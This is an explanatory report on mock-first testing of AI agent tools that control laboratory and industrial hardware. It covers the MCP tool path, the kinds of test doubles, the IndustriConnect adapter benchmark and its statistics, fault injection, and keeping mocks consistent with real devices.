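# Mock-first testing of AI agent tools that control physical hardware

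## How an AI agent reaches a machine, and what can stand in for the machine

In mock-first testing, developers connect an AI agent's tools to a program that imitates the physical equipment the tools will control. They fix the problems they find, and only then connect the real equipment. An AI agent here is a language model that acts by calling software tools and uses each result to decide its next step. Its tools may control a pipetting robot in a biology laboratory, a valve in a chemical plant or a robot arm on an assembly line.

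Mock-first testing combines two older practices. Programmers have long replaced awkward parts of a program, such as a database or mail server, with simple substitutes while they test the rest. Control engineers have long tested their controllers on simulated engines and plants before risking real ones. In an AI agent system, a chain of ordinary software connects a language model to a machine that can burn, spill or collide. The point in that chain where the substitute begins determines what a test can reveal.

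### The path of one command

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to set a laboratory heater to 60 degrees. The heater is a metal block with a small controller inside it. The controller uses Modbus, an industrial protocol from 1979 in which a device presents its data as numbered registers, each holding a 16-bit number. Writing to register 40 changes the target temperature, in tenths of a degree, and reading register 41 gives the temperature that the sensor measures.

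The agent has no direct access to those registers. It goes through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which agents discover and call tools. The core specification distinguishes three parts: the host is the application containing the language model, the client is a connector inside the host, and the server is a separate program that offers the tools (Model Context Protocol, 2025). They exchange messages in JSON-RPC, a text format that names a procedure and its arguments. The standard is widespread, with close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits in July 2026, according to Model Context Protocol (2026).

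The command then travels as follows.

1. The client asks the server for its list of tools. One entry has the name `set_temperature`, a sentence of description, and an input schema: a machine-readable statement that the tool takes one number, `celsius`, and cannot run without it.
2. The model selects that tool and supplies the argument 60. This structured request, with its named arguments and the result that comes back, is a tool call.
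3. The server checks the argument against the schema and runs the function that belongs to the tool's name.
4. That function hands over to the adapter, the code that turns a tool call into a command in the device's own protocol. The adapter checks that 60 lies within the permitted range, multiplies it by ten, and requests the value 600 in register 40.
5. The driver, a library that implements Modbus, opens a connection to the endpoint, which is the network address where the device answers commands. It sends twelve bytes, among them the code for "write one register", the register's number and the value 600.
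6. The heater's controller stores 600 as its new target, sends the same twelve bytes back as an acknowledgement, and starts to feed current to the heating element.

The reply returns along the same route. The driver decodes it, the adapter turns it into a result, the server passes the result to the client, and the model receives a line such as "target set to 60 °C". The tool path is everything between the agent and the device, from the tool definition through the adapter, driver and protocol to the endpoint.

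The acknowledgement arrives in milliseconds, but the block takes minutes to heat, so a successful result confirms only that the controller stored a number. An agent that needs a hot block has to call another tool to read the temperature, probably several times.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) defines two ways for a server to report failures. If the agent calls a tool that does not exist, the server returns a protocol error, which a model is less likely to be able to fix. If the agent asks for a temperature above the heater's limit, such as 160 degrees, the server returns an ordinary result with an error flag and a message that explains the problem. The model can read the message and try again with a lower number. A stand-in that never returns errors therefore leaves the agent's response to them untested.

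The July 2026 revision of MCP removed sessions, so each request is independent. A server that needs to connect one call with the next returns an identifier, which the model passes back as an argument. The heater still keeps its own state. Its target stays at 60 after the conversation ends, and the next agent to connect will find it there. Anything that stands in for the heater for more than one call has to keep that state too.

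### The Model Hardware Standard

MCP standardizes the upper half of the tool path, but developers still have to write the lower half, steps 4 to 6, separately for each instrument. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says integration usually takes a laboratory or factory weeks, if not months. To address this, it created the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), which began as a collaboration with the Janelia Research Campus of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. A first group of laboratories and manufacturers received it as a research preview in late August 2026. Fortune's *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard* (2026) reported that the standard works with any company's language model.

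MHS centres on a standardized driver. Every device, from any manufacturer, accepts a small set of basic commands such as "read" (get temperature) and "write" (set temperature), and announces itself in a standard format so agents can find it on a network. The heater command would become a write to the heater's temperature setting, and the same form of command would work for a thermocycler or an incubator from another manufacturer.

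An owner can also add plain-language notes to the driver about things the program code does not contain, such as the weight of a robot arm, which would otherwise be recorded only in a paper manual or known only to a technician. The driver uses these notes to generate a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what a user can adjust, and which safety limits apply. For an arm, a vendor can restrict the speeds and angles available to the AI, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude*. For the heater, the file would give a maximum temperature.

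An agent can reach an MHS driver through MCP, a command line, or code files. In one of Anthropic's trials, Claude repeatedly adjusted a laser and watched the beam through a camera until it had worked out how the adjustments affected the beam, then wrote a script that aligned the laser without further reasoning. Such a script sends its commands straight to the driver, so a stand-in that intercepts tool calls would miss them, but one at the driver or the endpoint would still receive them.

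The evidence for MHS so far comes from early projects described by Anthropic and its partners themselves, and the standard does not yet cover hardware without a programming interface. OpenMHP, an independent project with a similar aim, is designed to let users rehearse procedures. An instrument's package can include a simulated twin, and a "plan mode" runs a whole procedure through the driver's safety checks before anything moves. Its developers have so far tested the software only against simulators and imitations of vendors' libraries, not on physical instruments, and they advise anyone who tries it on one to use supervision and hardwired safety systems.

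### Kinds of stand-in

A stand-in is anything that takes the place of the real device in a test, from a fixed reply to a detailed simulator. Software testing has names for the simpler ones. *Test Double Patterns* (Meszaros, 2007) calls them all "test doubles", after film stunt doubles. A double must offer as much of the real component's interface as the test requires, but it need not behave exactly like that component. *Mocks Aren't Stubs* (Fowler, 2007) adopts this vocabulary and gives short definitions that fit the heater well.

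A stub gives canned answers. A stub heater might acknowledge every write and report 21.0 degrees for every read, whatever was written. Meszaros calls a stub that injects errors a saboteur. It might answer a write with a timeout, to show whether the adapter reports the failure or hangs. This is a small example of fault injection, the practice of deliberately causing errors to see how a system responds.

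A mock, in the strict sense, is set up with expectations about the calls it will receive. For example, the tester might specify that the adapter should write 600 to register 40 exactly once. The test then fails if the adapter does anything else, even if the final result looks right. Fowler calls this behaviour verification, as opposed to state verification, which checks only the final state. A spy falls between a stub and a mock. It gives canned answers but also records the calls for later inspection.

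A fake has a working implementation, but takes shortcuts that make it unfit for real use. Fowler's example is a database kept only in memory. A fake heater would store the target of 600 and return it when the agent next read it.

These terms have no settled meanings. Meszaros's *Mocks, Fakes, Stubs and Dummies*, which cross-references other writers' terms, lists "fake", "dummy" and "mock" as other names for what he calls a stub. People who build tools for hardware mostly use "mock" loosely, as this report does from here on, to mean a local program that answers device commands as the device's interface would, with little or no physics. Meszaros would call most such programs fakes.

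Engineers also use stand-ins that software testing rarely needs. One is replay, in which the test feeds the agent readings recorded in an earlier session with the real device. These readings include the sensor's real noise and drift, but they don't change in response to the agent's commands. If the heater reached 50 degrees in the recording, an agent that asks for 60 will still see the temperature climb to 50 and stop there.

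A simulator responds, because it computes how the equipment's state changes over time. For the heater, a single line of arithmetic is enough for a rough version:

T(next) = T + (Δt / C) × (P − k × (T − T(room)))

T is the block's temperature, Δt the time step, P the heating power, C the energy that warms the block by one degree, and k the rate at which the block loses heat for each degree above the room. If the room is at 20 degrees, C is 500 joules per degree, k is 1 watt per degree, and the heater delivers 60 watts, a block that starts at room temperature warms by 0.12 degrees in the first second. It reaches 60 degrees after about nine minutes and would level off at 80 if the controller never reduced the power.

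A digital twin is a simulator that engineers build to match one particular machine or plant and keep up to date with its data. A digital twin of this heater could use the same equation, but engineers would estimate C and k from its logs, and estimate them again as the insulation aged.

A developer can also keep the real control software and remove only the machine. *Enabling high‐throughput biology with flexible open‐source automation* describes how Pyhamilton, a Python library for Hamilton's liquid-handling robots, can simulate a procedure through Hamilton's own run-control software. For the heater, a developer would run the controller's program on a desktop computer with no heater attached. The program would accept the 600 and turn the power up. It might then correctly raise a heating-failure alarm, but only because the test setup left its sensor input unchanged.

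A hardware-in-the-loop test closes that loop by running real control hardware against a simulated machine or environment. The heater's actual circuit board would be wired to a computer that simulated the hot metal. The computer would measure the board's power output, use the equation above to calculate the resulting temperature, and return the voltage that a sensor would produce at that temperature.

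### Four places to make the substitution

Each of these stand-ins replaces everything beyond the point where the developer attaches it. The table shows the heater command sent down the path four times, with the stand-in attached closer to the hardware each time.

| Substitution at | What still runs for real | Errors that can appear | Errors that cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool function | The model, the MCP client and server, the tool definition | Wrong tool; missing argument; 140 in place of 60 because the agent used Fahrenheit; a misread reply | Anything in the adapter or beyond |
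| The driver | All of that, and the adapter | 60 written in place of 600, so that the target becomes 6 degrees; wrong register; absent limit check; commands in the wrong order | Malformed bytes, timeouts, lost connections |
| The network endpoint | All of that, and the driver with its protocol library | Swapped bytes; slow or missing replies; failure to reconnect; collisions between simultaneous requests | Peculiarities of the heater's own firmware; anything thermal |
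| The physical process | Everything, including the heater's controller and firmware | Refused settings; alarms; a control loop that overshoots 60 degrees | A loose sensor, worn insulation, or anything else absent from the thermal model |

Makers of laboratory robots commonly replace the driver with a stand-in, because their software already separates the driver from the code that calls it. *PyLabRobot* describes an open-source library of the same name in which the user always works with the same liquid-handler interface, and an exchangeable "backend" communicates with the particular robot. Opentrons' *Hardware Control Reference* documents a similar arrangement, in which the interface to the company's robots accepts either a real controller or a simulator as its backend.

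The more state a driver-level stand-in tracks, the more errors it can catch. UniteLabs' *Simulation*, documentation from a laboratory-automation company, describes mocks that track the volume in every well of a plate and the presence of every pipette tip. They therefore catch commands to draw more liquid than a well contains, draw liquid without a tip, or place two objects in the same position. They do not check whether the arm can reach a position without hitting something, and flow rates and waiting times have no effect on them. To move from the mock to the robot, a developer changes only one class name in the procedure's code.

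Replacing the machine with a mock at the endpoint requires no code changes. *IndustriConnect* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype set of MCP adapters for industrial protocols. Each of the main adapters has a local mock that listens at an address on the developer's computer. To connect the adapter to a plant's controller instead, the developer changes the address, and the MCP layer stays the same.

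Some products don't fit neatly into any one row of the table. One is MCP-U, which connects agents to microcontrollers, the small chips inside hobby and industrial electronics. MCP-U's *Virtual Mock Testing* describes a mock that replaces the connection inside the client software. The client still goes through its normal discovery of the device, but it opens no serial port and sends no network packets, so testing with the mock would not reveal a fault in the code that handles either. The mock provides only one virtual pin, which produces a noisy sine wave, and a tool that switches a light and reports success. An agent can use it to practise reading data, but nothing the agent does will change the wave.

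A project can use substitutes at several levels, as Chapin, Dunn and colleagues (2024) describe in *HEART*. HEART is a toolkit from Canada's National Research Council for controllers that correct the blurring of telescope images, typically 500 to 2,000 times a second. In tests of single functions, the build process replaces a system call with a wrapper that either calls the real function or returns a preset value, so a tester can trigger a low-level failure on demand. Trivial imitations of vendors' device libraries let the team compile its hardware code on computers that lack the originals. For whole-system tests, a stand-alone program sends simulated camera pixels over a network socket, and another receives the commands meant for the telescope's deformable mirror. A configuration file selects the real hardware or the simulator, so switching between them doesn't require recompiling the program.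 The quick tests can run after every change to the code, and the whole-system tests cover the interactions between components.

Meszaros warned that a careless substitution can remove the part that the test was meant to check, and this applies at every depth. For example, a test with a stand-in at the tool function can't show whether the adapter converts 60 to 600. Meszaros also advised keeping at least one test that runs without any double.

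### Borderline cases

Some current stand-ins fit the definitions badly, and the misfits show what the definitions turn on.

A language model can stand in for the machine by inventing the tool's replies, as in Strands Agents' *ToolSimulator*, part of a software kit for testing agents. The developer writes a tool's name, parameters and description and may leave the function body empty, because it never runs. When the agent calls the tool, a second language model receives the tool's schema, the agent's arguments and a record of the simulated state, and writes a plausible reply. Tools can share state, so a reading can reflect an earlier setting. ToolSimulator's developers argue against fixed replies because they fail when a later answer should depend on an earlier action, and against live calls because they have real side effects.

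Here the language model replaces the tool function. It does more than a stub, because its replies vary with the request, but it is not a simulator like the heater equation, because no fixed rule connects one state with the next. Ten seconds after the command, the equation gives 21.2 degrees, while a language model might well answer 60.0, the value a reader of the conversation would expect.

*SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) examined how often such replies are right for software tools. Its simulator first checks the form of a call with ordinary code, then a language model judges whether the values make sense and writes the response. The paper compared the simulator with 20 tools from ACEBench, a benchmark whose tools are deterministic programs, so every call had a known correct answer. The simulated reply matched the program's in 151 of 161 calls (94 percent), and for 14 of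 the 20 tools it matched every time. Most mismatches came from the order of checks, for instance whether a tool verifies the user's identity before or after it examines the parameters.

This is less reassuring for a test of hardware tools. The errors were confined to six tools, and the other 14 were perfect, so the risk of error for the heater depends on which group it resembles. If errors were independent, a sequence of ten calls would be free of them only a little over half the time. None of the benchmark tools has a temperature that drifts or a motor that stalls. Castellani and colleagues built their system to produce training material on a large scale, and they consider hand-built environments with programmed tools naturally suited to evaluation, where reproducibility and a known right answer matter most. Invented replies can show whether an agent picks sensible tools in a sensible order,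 but they are a poor basis for judging what a device would do.

PyLabRobot's "chatterbox" backend is a stub that replaces the robot's driver and only prints each operation the robot would have performed. K-Dense's *pylabrobot skill*, a set of instructions for agents that use the library, warns that this printout proves nothing about calibration, collisions or how liquids behave. A test that uses the chatterbox can still fail for valid reasons, because it runs PyLabRobot's real code for tracking tips and volumes, which sits in the layer above the driver.

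Glama's *plr-mcp* page documents an MCP server that offers PyLabRobot's functions as tools, including one that sets the temperature of a heater-shaker. The server uses the chatterbox by default and labels each result as simulated or not, so that nobody mistakes a printed number for a measurement. It has working connections for three makes of liquid handler, but the connection to a real heater-shaker is explicitly left for each laboratory to write. An agent can therefore set the temperature to 60 degrees and receive a successful reply before anyone has written the code to control the real device.

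A mock that includes a little physics is harder to classify. The Modbus mock in IndustriConnect updates once a second, with the heater's power affecting temperature and the state of a pump affecting pressure and flow. It computes how state changes over time, which is the definition of a simulator, but its purpose is to give the adapter realistic values to read, and nobody fitted those values to an actual tank. Xavier and colleagues call their workflow closest to digital-twin practice, but with the narrower goal of checking the adapter's behaviour, its blocked writes and its recovery after a restart.

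The practical way to classify such a program is by what the test checks. If the test checks whether the adapter returns register 41 correctly, the program serves as a mock, and any changing number will do. If it checks whether the agent waits long enough before adding a sample, the program serves as a simulator, and the result is only as reliable as the program's thermal model. Fidelity is how closely a stand-in matches the real device in the respects a test depends on. It depends on the test as well as the stand-in, so the one-second loop can have high fidelity for the first test and none for the second.

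### Why start with a mock

The most obvious reason to test on a mock first is to avoid damage. Suppose the tool function and the adapter both multiply the temperature by ten, because the author of each thought the other didn't. The command for 60 degrees then writes 6,000, which sets a target of 600 degrees. On a mock, the test fails and the mistake takes a minute to fix. On the real heater, it could cause damage unless there is an interlock, a protection in or beside the equipment that blocks a dangerous state whatever the software commands.

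Limited machine time is another reason to use mocks. Engineers often get only short windows of access to production equipment, as Xavier and colleagues point out, and plants may begin an integration with incomplete register maps. Time on a laboratory robot shared by several research groups is also scarce, and each trial may use up reagents and samples. With mocks, engineers can develop the software while the machine does its ordinary work, or before it arrives.

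A simulator can also make tests faster and more repeatable. With the numbers given earlier, the block needs nine minutes to reach 60 degrees and about half an hour to cool to within a degree of the room. Thirty trials would occupy the heater for about twenty hours, and a warm afternoon would change the conditions between trials. A simulator with its own clock can run them in seconds, each from the same starting point. Meszaros reports a comparable gain in ordinary software, where his team's tests ran 50 times faster after it replaced a database with tables in memory. Repeatability matters more with an agent than with a conventional program, because the language model may act differently from run to run. If the device varies as well, a developer cannot tell which one caused a failure.

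A mock can also simulate faults on demand. Cutting a working heater's cable thirty times to test an agent's response would be impractical, and some faults, such as a sensor that sticks at a believable value, are hard to produce on real equipment.

None of this requires good physics, and UniteLabs argues for leaving the physics out. A physical model gives false confidence where it is wrong and false alarms where it is too cautious, whereas with a mock that tracks only logical state, it is clear what has been tested. Such a mock finds mistakes of arithmetic, indexing and sequence, which are the easiest to fix, and leaves other mistakes to be found on hardware. The argument is sound for a pipetting procedure whose worst outcome is a spoiled plate, but weaker where the first physical error is expensive. For a heavy arm beside a glass reactor, a crude collision model that raises ten false alarms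 may well be worth having if it also prevents one crash.

Whatever the developer decides, a system will still behave somewhat differently in simulation than on real equipment. Roboticists call this difference the sim-to-real gap. Even a small error can cause one, as in the heater example. The simulated block loses 1 watt for each degree above room temperature. If the real block sits in a draught and loses 1.6 watts per degree, it levels off at 57.5 degrees at full power. An agent that follows the plan "set 60, wait until the reading is 60, add the sample" finishes in nine minutes in simulation but waits indefinitely on the real equipment, even though every line of code on the tool path is correct.

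A mock can also differ from the real machine in ways unrelated to physics. According to the current UniteLabs guide, the function that checks whether a robot has finished starting up does not return the expected status in the mock, so code that relies on it would behave differently there. Other differences come from things the developer did not think to imitate. At the biotechnology company Genentech, for example, protein samples foamed, and researchers had to help Claude recognize this as a physical problem and not a software bug.

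## Testing the tool path against local mocks

IndustriConnect, the prototype set of MCP adapters for industrial equipment, is a good case for working out what a pass against a mock means because its tests are documented in detail. It has modules for ten protocols. Xavier and colleagues tested the three whose mocks were stable enough for repeated runs, and treat the other seven only as a sign that the design extends beyond those three.

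### Three protocols, one form of reply

The first of the three protocols is Modbus, which the heater in the previous section uses to expose its registers. In the second, MQTT, devices send messages under named topics to a central program called the broker, which forwards each message to every client subscribed to that topic. IndustriConnect pairs MQTT with Sparkplug B, a convention that gives industrial messages a standard format and has devices announce when they come online. The third, OPC UA, presents equipment as a tree of typed variables, or nodes, that a client can browse, read and write.

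All three adapters reply in the same format, with four fields. `success` is true if the requested action had the expected result and false otherwise. `data` holds the content, such as register values. `error` gives a machine-readable reason for a failure, and `meta` records the endpoint, the time taken and the number of attempts. If an agent reads the heater's temperature, `data` might contain 214, meaning 21.4 degrees. If the heater is unplugged, `success` is false and `error` gives the lost connection as the reason.

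Engineers can also disable writes, using the `MODBUS_WRITES_ENABLED` setting for Modbus. While it is off, the adapter refuses every write and reports the refusal in `error`, so an agent can tell a forbidden action from a broken connection.

The Modbus mock has 100 writable registers for settings such as valve position, heater power and fan speed, and 100 read-only registers for measurements such as pressure and tank level. It also has 200 single-bit values. The OPC UA mock has eight sensors and six actuators, and uses the same simple physics as the Modbus mock. The MQTT mock combines a working broker with a program that publishes sine-wave readings for two imaginary devices.

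### What the benchmark ran

In these tests, Xavier and colleagues turned typical requests into fixed sequences of tool calls. A script sent the same sequences every time, so no language model chose any actions, and fixed rules decided whether each run succeeded. In *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) get similar repeatability by replacing the language model with a mock that returns preset decisions, while keeping the rest of the agent program in the test.

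| Suite | Tasks | Runs | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 16 tasks, such as writing a register and reading it back, 30 times each | 480 | 780 |
| Fault-injected | 7 tasks that contain a bad request, 30 times each | 210 | 270 |
| Stress | 12 tasks with simultaneous calls, rapid reads or a restart, 10 times each | 120 | 1,770 |
| Recovery | A restart for each of the 3 adapters, 20 times each | 60 | Apparently not counted |

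The published totals are 870 runs and 2,820 tool calls. The stress suite's task descriptions imply 1,770 calls, and the first three suites already add up to 2,820, so the call total seems to omit the recovery runs. More than half of the calls, 1,500, come from three tests that each read from an adapter fifty times in quick succession.

The paper also gives two different numbers of recovery trials. Its description of the design gives 20 per adapter, or 60 altogether, and the total of 870 depends on there being 60. Its results section gives 60 per adapter, which would make 180.

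All 480 normal runs and all 210 fault-injected runs passed. The median time was 1.4 milliseconds for Modbus tasks and 7.3 for OPC UA tasks. Those times measure only software overhead, because the adapters and mocks ran on one computer.

### Writing 70,000 to a 16-bit register

One of the fault-injected tests covers a number too large for its 16-bit register, which holds whole numbers from 0 to 65,535.

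1. The script calls the Modbus write tool with the value 70,000.
2. The adapter compares the value with the permitted range before it sends anything to the mock.
3. The adapter returns `success` as false, with "range overflow" as the type of error.
4. The judge passes the run if the adapter refused the value.

The number 70,000 takes 17 digits in binary, and software that keeps only the last 16 truncates it to 4,464. The heater's target would then be 446.4 degrees, and the agent might still receive a report of success.

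An earlier version of this test accepted either refusal or truncation. A 16-bit register cannot hold 70,000, so those are almost the only possible outcomes besides a crash, and the test passed whether or not the adapter had a range check. Xavier and colleagues replaced it with the version above, which fails if the adapter lacks the check.

A developer can find tests that miss faults by breaking the code on purpose, a technique called mutation testing. If a test still passes after the range check is removed, it can't detect that the check is missing. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (Owotogbe, Kumara et al., 2026) cites research in which tests that caught more planted faults also tended to catch more real ones, at least under controlled conditions.

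Their own study of 833 confirmed faults from 473 collections of MCP server code gives a reason to do this for the write switch too. One recurring problem was a setting that the server accepts but does not enforce. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) found that faults in settings and configuration were the most common kind. A write-disable switch with this fault would look correct in the configuration file while the adapter kept operating valves.

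IndustriConnect tests its switch for disabling writes. The script starts the Modbus server with writes disabled, attempts one write and checks for a refusal, which the server returned in all 30 runs. An adapter that sent the write before returning the refusal would also pass, so the test would be stronger if it then read the register. The benchmark has no such test for MQTT or OPC UA.

The judge's rule for the fault suite is also fairly lenient. A run passes if the adapter returns a well-formed error of a recognizable type. Reading a nonexistent Modbus register and writing text to a numeric OPC UA variable both produce a "protocol error", although an agent would have to correct the address in the first case and the value in the second.

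### Restarting the MQTT broker

The stress suite includes a test that interrupts each adapter's connection. The script makes a call, stops the mock, makes a second call that should fail, restarts the mock, waits one second and makes a third call that should succeed. With MQTT, this test failed in all ten runs.

The cause was a reconnect timer in paho, the software library that the MQTT adapter uses. Paho tries to reconnect in the background, but it waits at least one second before its first attempt and longer before each later one, so the third call arrived before the connection was back. The Modbus library tries to reconnect at the next call. The OPC UA adapter checks the connection before each operation and opens a new one if the old one is dead.

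In the separate recovery suite, the script waited three seconds after the restart, and Xavier and colleagues report 100 percent recovery for MQTT. The two results are compatible, but neither percentage measures how the adapter performs without the wait. A more useful test would call the adapter every tenth of a second after the restart and record when a call first succeeded. An engineer could then compare that time with how long the process can safely run without commands.

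Xavier and colleagues consider the failure a real limitation rather than an artefact of the test, and recommend either tuning the delay or adding a connection check like the one for OPC UA. The failure is arguably the paper's most informative result because it gave the developers something to fix.

### What thirty passes are worth

If a test passes 30 times out of 30, how often could the adapter still fail? Let p be the true chance of failure in one run. If the runs are independent, the chance that n runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

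(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

The rule of three estimates the 95 percent upper limit on a failure rate as 3/n after n runs without a failure. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had seen no complications in a series of operations and might conclude that there was no risk. For 30 runs without a failure, the rule gives a limit of 10 percent, and the exact equation gives 9.5 percent. An adapter that failed one time in ten would still pass 30 runs in a row about 4 percent of the time. For the stress tests, with ten runs each, the exact limit after a perfect score would be 26 percent.

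Lowering the limit to 1 percent takes about 300 clean runs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives 299 for the same limit in safety tests of language models, provided the trials are approximately independent. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) cautions that repeated attempts at one task cannot simply be counted as independent trials.

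Most of IndustriConnect's runs don't meet that condition. The range check is ordinary code that compares 70,000 with 65,535. If it works once, it will work 30 times, and repeating it 3,000 times would not meaningfully lower the limit to 0.1 percent. The 210 fault-injected runs are closer to seven observations than to 210. The developers also chose those seven bad requests by hand rather than randomly sampling what an agent might send, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate for agents' requests.

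Different inputs would be more useful than repetitions. For the range check, a developer could try 65,535, which the adapter should accept, then 65,536, −1, 60.5 and the word "sixty". The normal suite's Modbus write test does vary the value, but only by adding the repetition number to 40, which gives 30 consecutive values in the middle of the safe range.

Repeating a test is useful when timing varies, as with simultaneous calls or a restart, because a fault may appear only when two events happen in a particular order. The benchmark should therefore repeat its timing-dependent tasks more often than its simple ones, but it repeats the simple tasks 30 times and the timing-dependent ones 10 times.

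### A valve at 600 percent

A correct range check can also let through a value that makes no physical sense. Suppose a valve controller stores position in tenths of a percent, so 0 means closed and 1,000 means fully open, but the tool's description doesn't state the unit. An agent trying to open the valve to 60 percent uses hundredths of a percent instead and sends 6,000.

The adapter accepts 6,000 because it lies between 0 and 65,535, even though that value would mean the valve is 600 percent open. A mock that only stores what it receives puts 6,000 in the register. The agent reads 6,000 back and concludes that the command worked. A write-and-read-back test against this mock would pass every time.

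A real controller might reject a valve position above 1,000, or it might treat it as fully open and flood the tank. The test can't show which, because nobody built that behaviour into the mock. The 16-bit check allows 65,536 values, but only 1,001 of them are valid positions for this valve.

The fix is to give each register its own limit, taken from the device's manual, and to test that the adapter refuses 1,001. Fixed limits still can't handle values that are safe only some of the time. For example, opening the valve fully may be fine when the tank is empty but dangerous when it is nearly full.

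If someone did send 6,000 to a real valve through IndustriConnect, it might also be hard to find out who. Xavier and colleagues point out that the write switch does not authenticate callers. Every call has the same privileges as the adapter, which keeps no tamper-evident log. They recommend adding authentication and such a log, along with human approval for safety-critical writes.

They acknowledge that they tested only with mocks on a single computer, without real equipment or a real network. They also left out OPC UA methods, which are functions a client can call on the equipment, because that part of the mock was not stable enough.

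### Faults in the replies

All seven faults that IndustriConnect injects are bad requests, such as an invalid address, a value of the wrong type, or an empty topic. They test whether the adapter handles an agent's mistakes, but not whether the agent handles bad replies, which it also has to do in operation.

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) describes MCP-Injector, a program that sits between the agent and the MCP server and can introduce six kinds of fault. The examples here apply those faults to the heater's replies.

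| Fault | What the agent might receive |
|---|---|
| Minor mistake | 27.4 degrees in place of 21.4 |
| Incorrect output | "Heater on" when it is off |
| Invalid output | Text where the tool's schema promises a number |
| Explicit error | An error message and no reading |
| Delayed response | The correct reading, 30 seconds late |
| Silent drop | Nothing at all |

Each fault can be permanent, occur once, or come and go in bursts. To choose a realistic mixture, Iannillo and colleagues used a language model to classify 57,240 discussions of problems and code changes from 1,774 public MCP projects. Of the failures they used, 71.2 percent were explicit errors, 19.1 percent were wrong content without an error message, and 9.7 percent were delays or missing replies. With faults in these proportions, the tested agents' average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10.

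These are shares of reported problems, not rates of failure in use. Iannillo and colleagues warn that public reports over-represent persistent faults, which are easier to reproduce. Silent errors are probably under-represented, since users can't report wrong readings they don't notice. For a heater, a silent error that turns 21.4 into 27.4 is more dangerous than an error message, because the agent gets no signal to stop.

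MCP-Injector alters a reply after the adapter has finished with it, so it tests the agent but not the adapter's own error handling. To test the adapter, a developer has to make the mock at the endpoint send faulty replies, such as half a message or a repeat of an old reading.

Neither IndustriConnect's seven faults nor a simple timeout covers a write whose outcome is unknown. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) presents BACKDROP, a benchmark in which an application sometimes returns the same error whether or not it has carried out a write. An agent that repeats the command without checking may cause the write to happen twice. Writing 600 to the heater's register twice does no harm, but telling a pump to dispense 50 microlitres twice puts 100 microlitres in the tube.

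A mock can reproduce both cases by dropping the connection after carrying out the command in one run and before carrying it out in the other. The adapter can't distinguish the two runs, so it should report the outcome as unknown. IndustriConnect's `success` field has no value for this, so the `error` field would have to convey it. An adapter that retries automatically could dispense a second dose without the agent's involvement, and checking the number of attempts in `meta` is one way to detect this.

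### Keeping the mock in step with the device

Every test so far assumes that the mock responds as the device would. A contract test checks this by sending the same requests to both and comparing the replies. When the device isn't available, developers can compare the mock's replies with recordings of the device's earlier traffic.

PyMeasure's *Writing tests*, part of the documentation for a Python library that controls laboratory instruments, explains how to create such recordings. The developer operates the instrument through a program called a generator, which logs each command, the messages to and from the instrument, and the result. The generator then writes tests from the log. In the documentation's example, the developer sets the target of an oven controller, the TC038, to 60. The driver sends a message that contains 0258, which is 600 in hexadecimal, and the controller replies "OK".

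The resulting test needs no oven. It runs the driver again and fails if the message differs from the recorded one. If a later code change removed the multiplication by ten, the driver would send 003C, which is 60 in hexadecimal, and the test would fail.

The recording preserves everything the driver did, including its mistakes. If the driver used the wrong scale, the generated test would require the wrong scale too, so someone has to check the first recording against the manual or a thermometer. Recordings also go out of date when the manufacturer changes the firmware. PyMeasure therefore keeps a second set of tests for connected instruments, which run only if the developer supplies an instrument's address. In one documented example, the tests with and without hardware both set a voltage of 0.345 and check that it reads back as 0.3.

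python-kasa's *Contributing*, a guide for developers of a library for smart-home devices, describes a way to share this work. Owners run a script that queries their device and saves its answers, so the library's developers can test models they have never had. They can also run the tests on a real device, though the guide warns that this changes the device's state. That hardly matters for a lamp, but on a furnace it would need planning.

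The comparison is fair only if the same code runs in both cases. UniteLabs' *Testing* recommends replacing only the lowest layer, which carries bytes to and from the instrument, and starting in simulation mode by default.

*ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough published comparison of this kind, though it covers office software. Li and colleagues built mocks of Gmail, Slack and three other services and checked them against 169 recorded exchanges with real accounts. They found and fixed 11 types of error in the mocks. Some were small, such as including an empty field that the real service leaves out. Others affected behaviour, such as returning a fixed value where the real service calculates one, or changing the wrong things after a command. They also listed 65 peculiarities of the real services and wrote 328 automatic tests to keep the mocks consistent with them.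 All the recordings were made or refreshed within two weeks of the experiments.

A recording can answer only the requests made during the session. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) records an agent's tool calls, then runs the agent again with a fault in one of the replies. Calls get the recorded replies until the agent departs from the recording, after which they go to the live tool. With physical equipment, those later calls should go to a mock instead, because a fault such as a false temperature reading could lead the agent to send a real command.

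Recordings of normal work also contain few errors. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Persona*, sent deliberately invalid calls to real software services, because documentation often leaves out how a service handles them. An engineer could do the same for the valve by putting the real controller on a bench with no valve attached, sending it 6,000, and recording its response.

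## Testing the agent's decisions on simulated equipment

An agent can misuse a tool that works correctly. A script sent every tool call in the IndustriConnect benchmark, so the benchmark tested the adapters but not the choices a language model would make in operation.

*Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (dos Reis and Dravid, 2026) describes an MCP server for electron microscopes that has separate tests for its code and for a language model's decisions. The server offers 30 tools and runs against a simulated microscope. One group of 120 tests checks the code without a language model, for example whether the server rejects a malformed request and whether a long analysis starts and stops on command. All 120 pass every time. Another 15 tests give a language model a request in plain words, such as to acquire an image, start an analysis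 and report when a feature shifts, and check whether the model picks the right tools and arguments in the right order. Between 12 and 15 of these pass, depending on the run.

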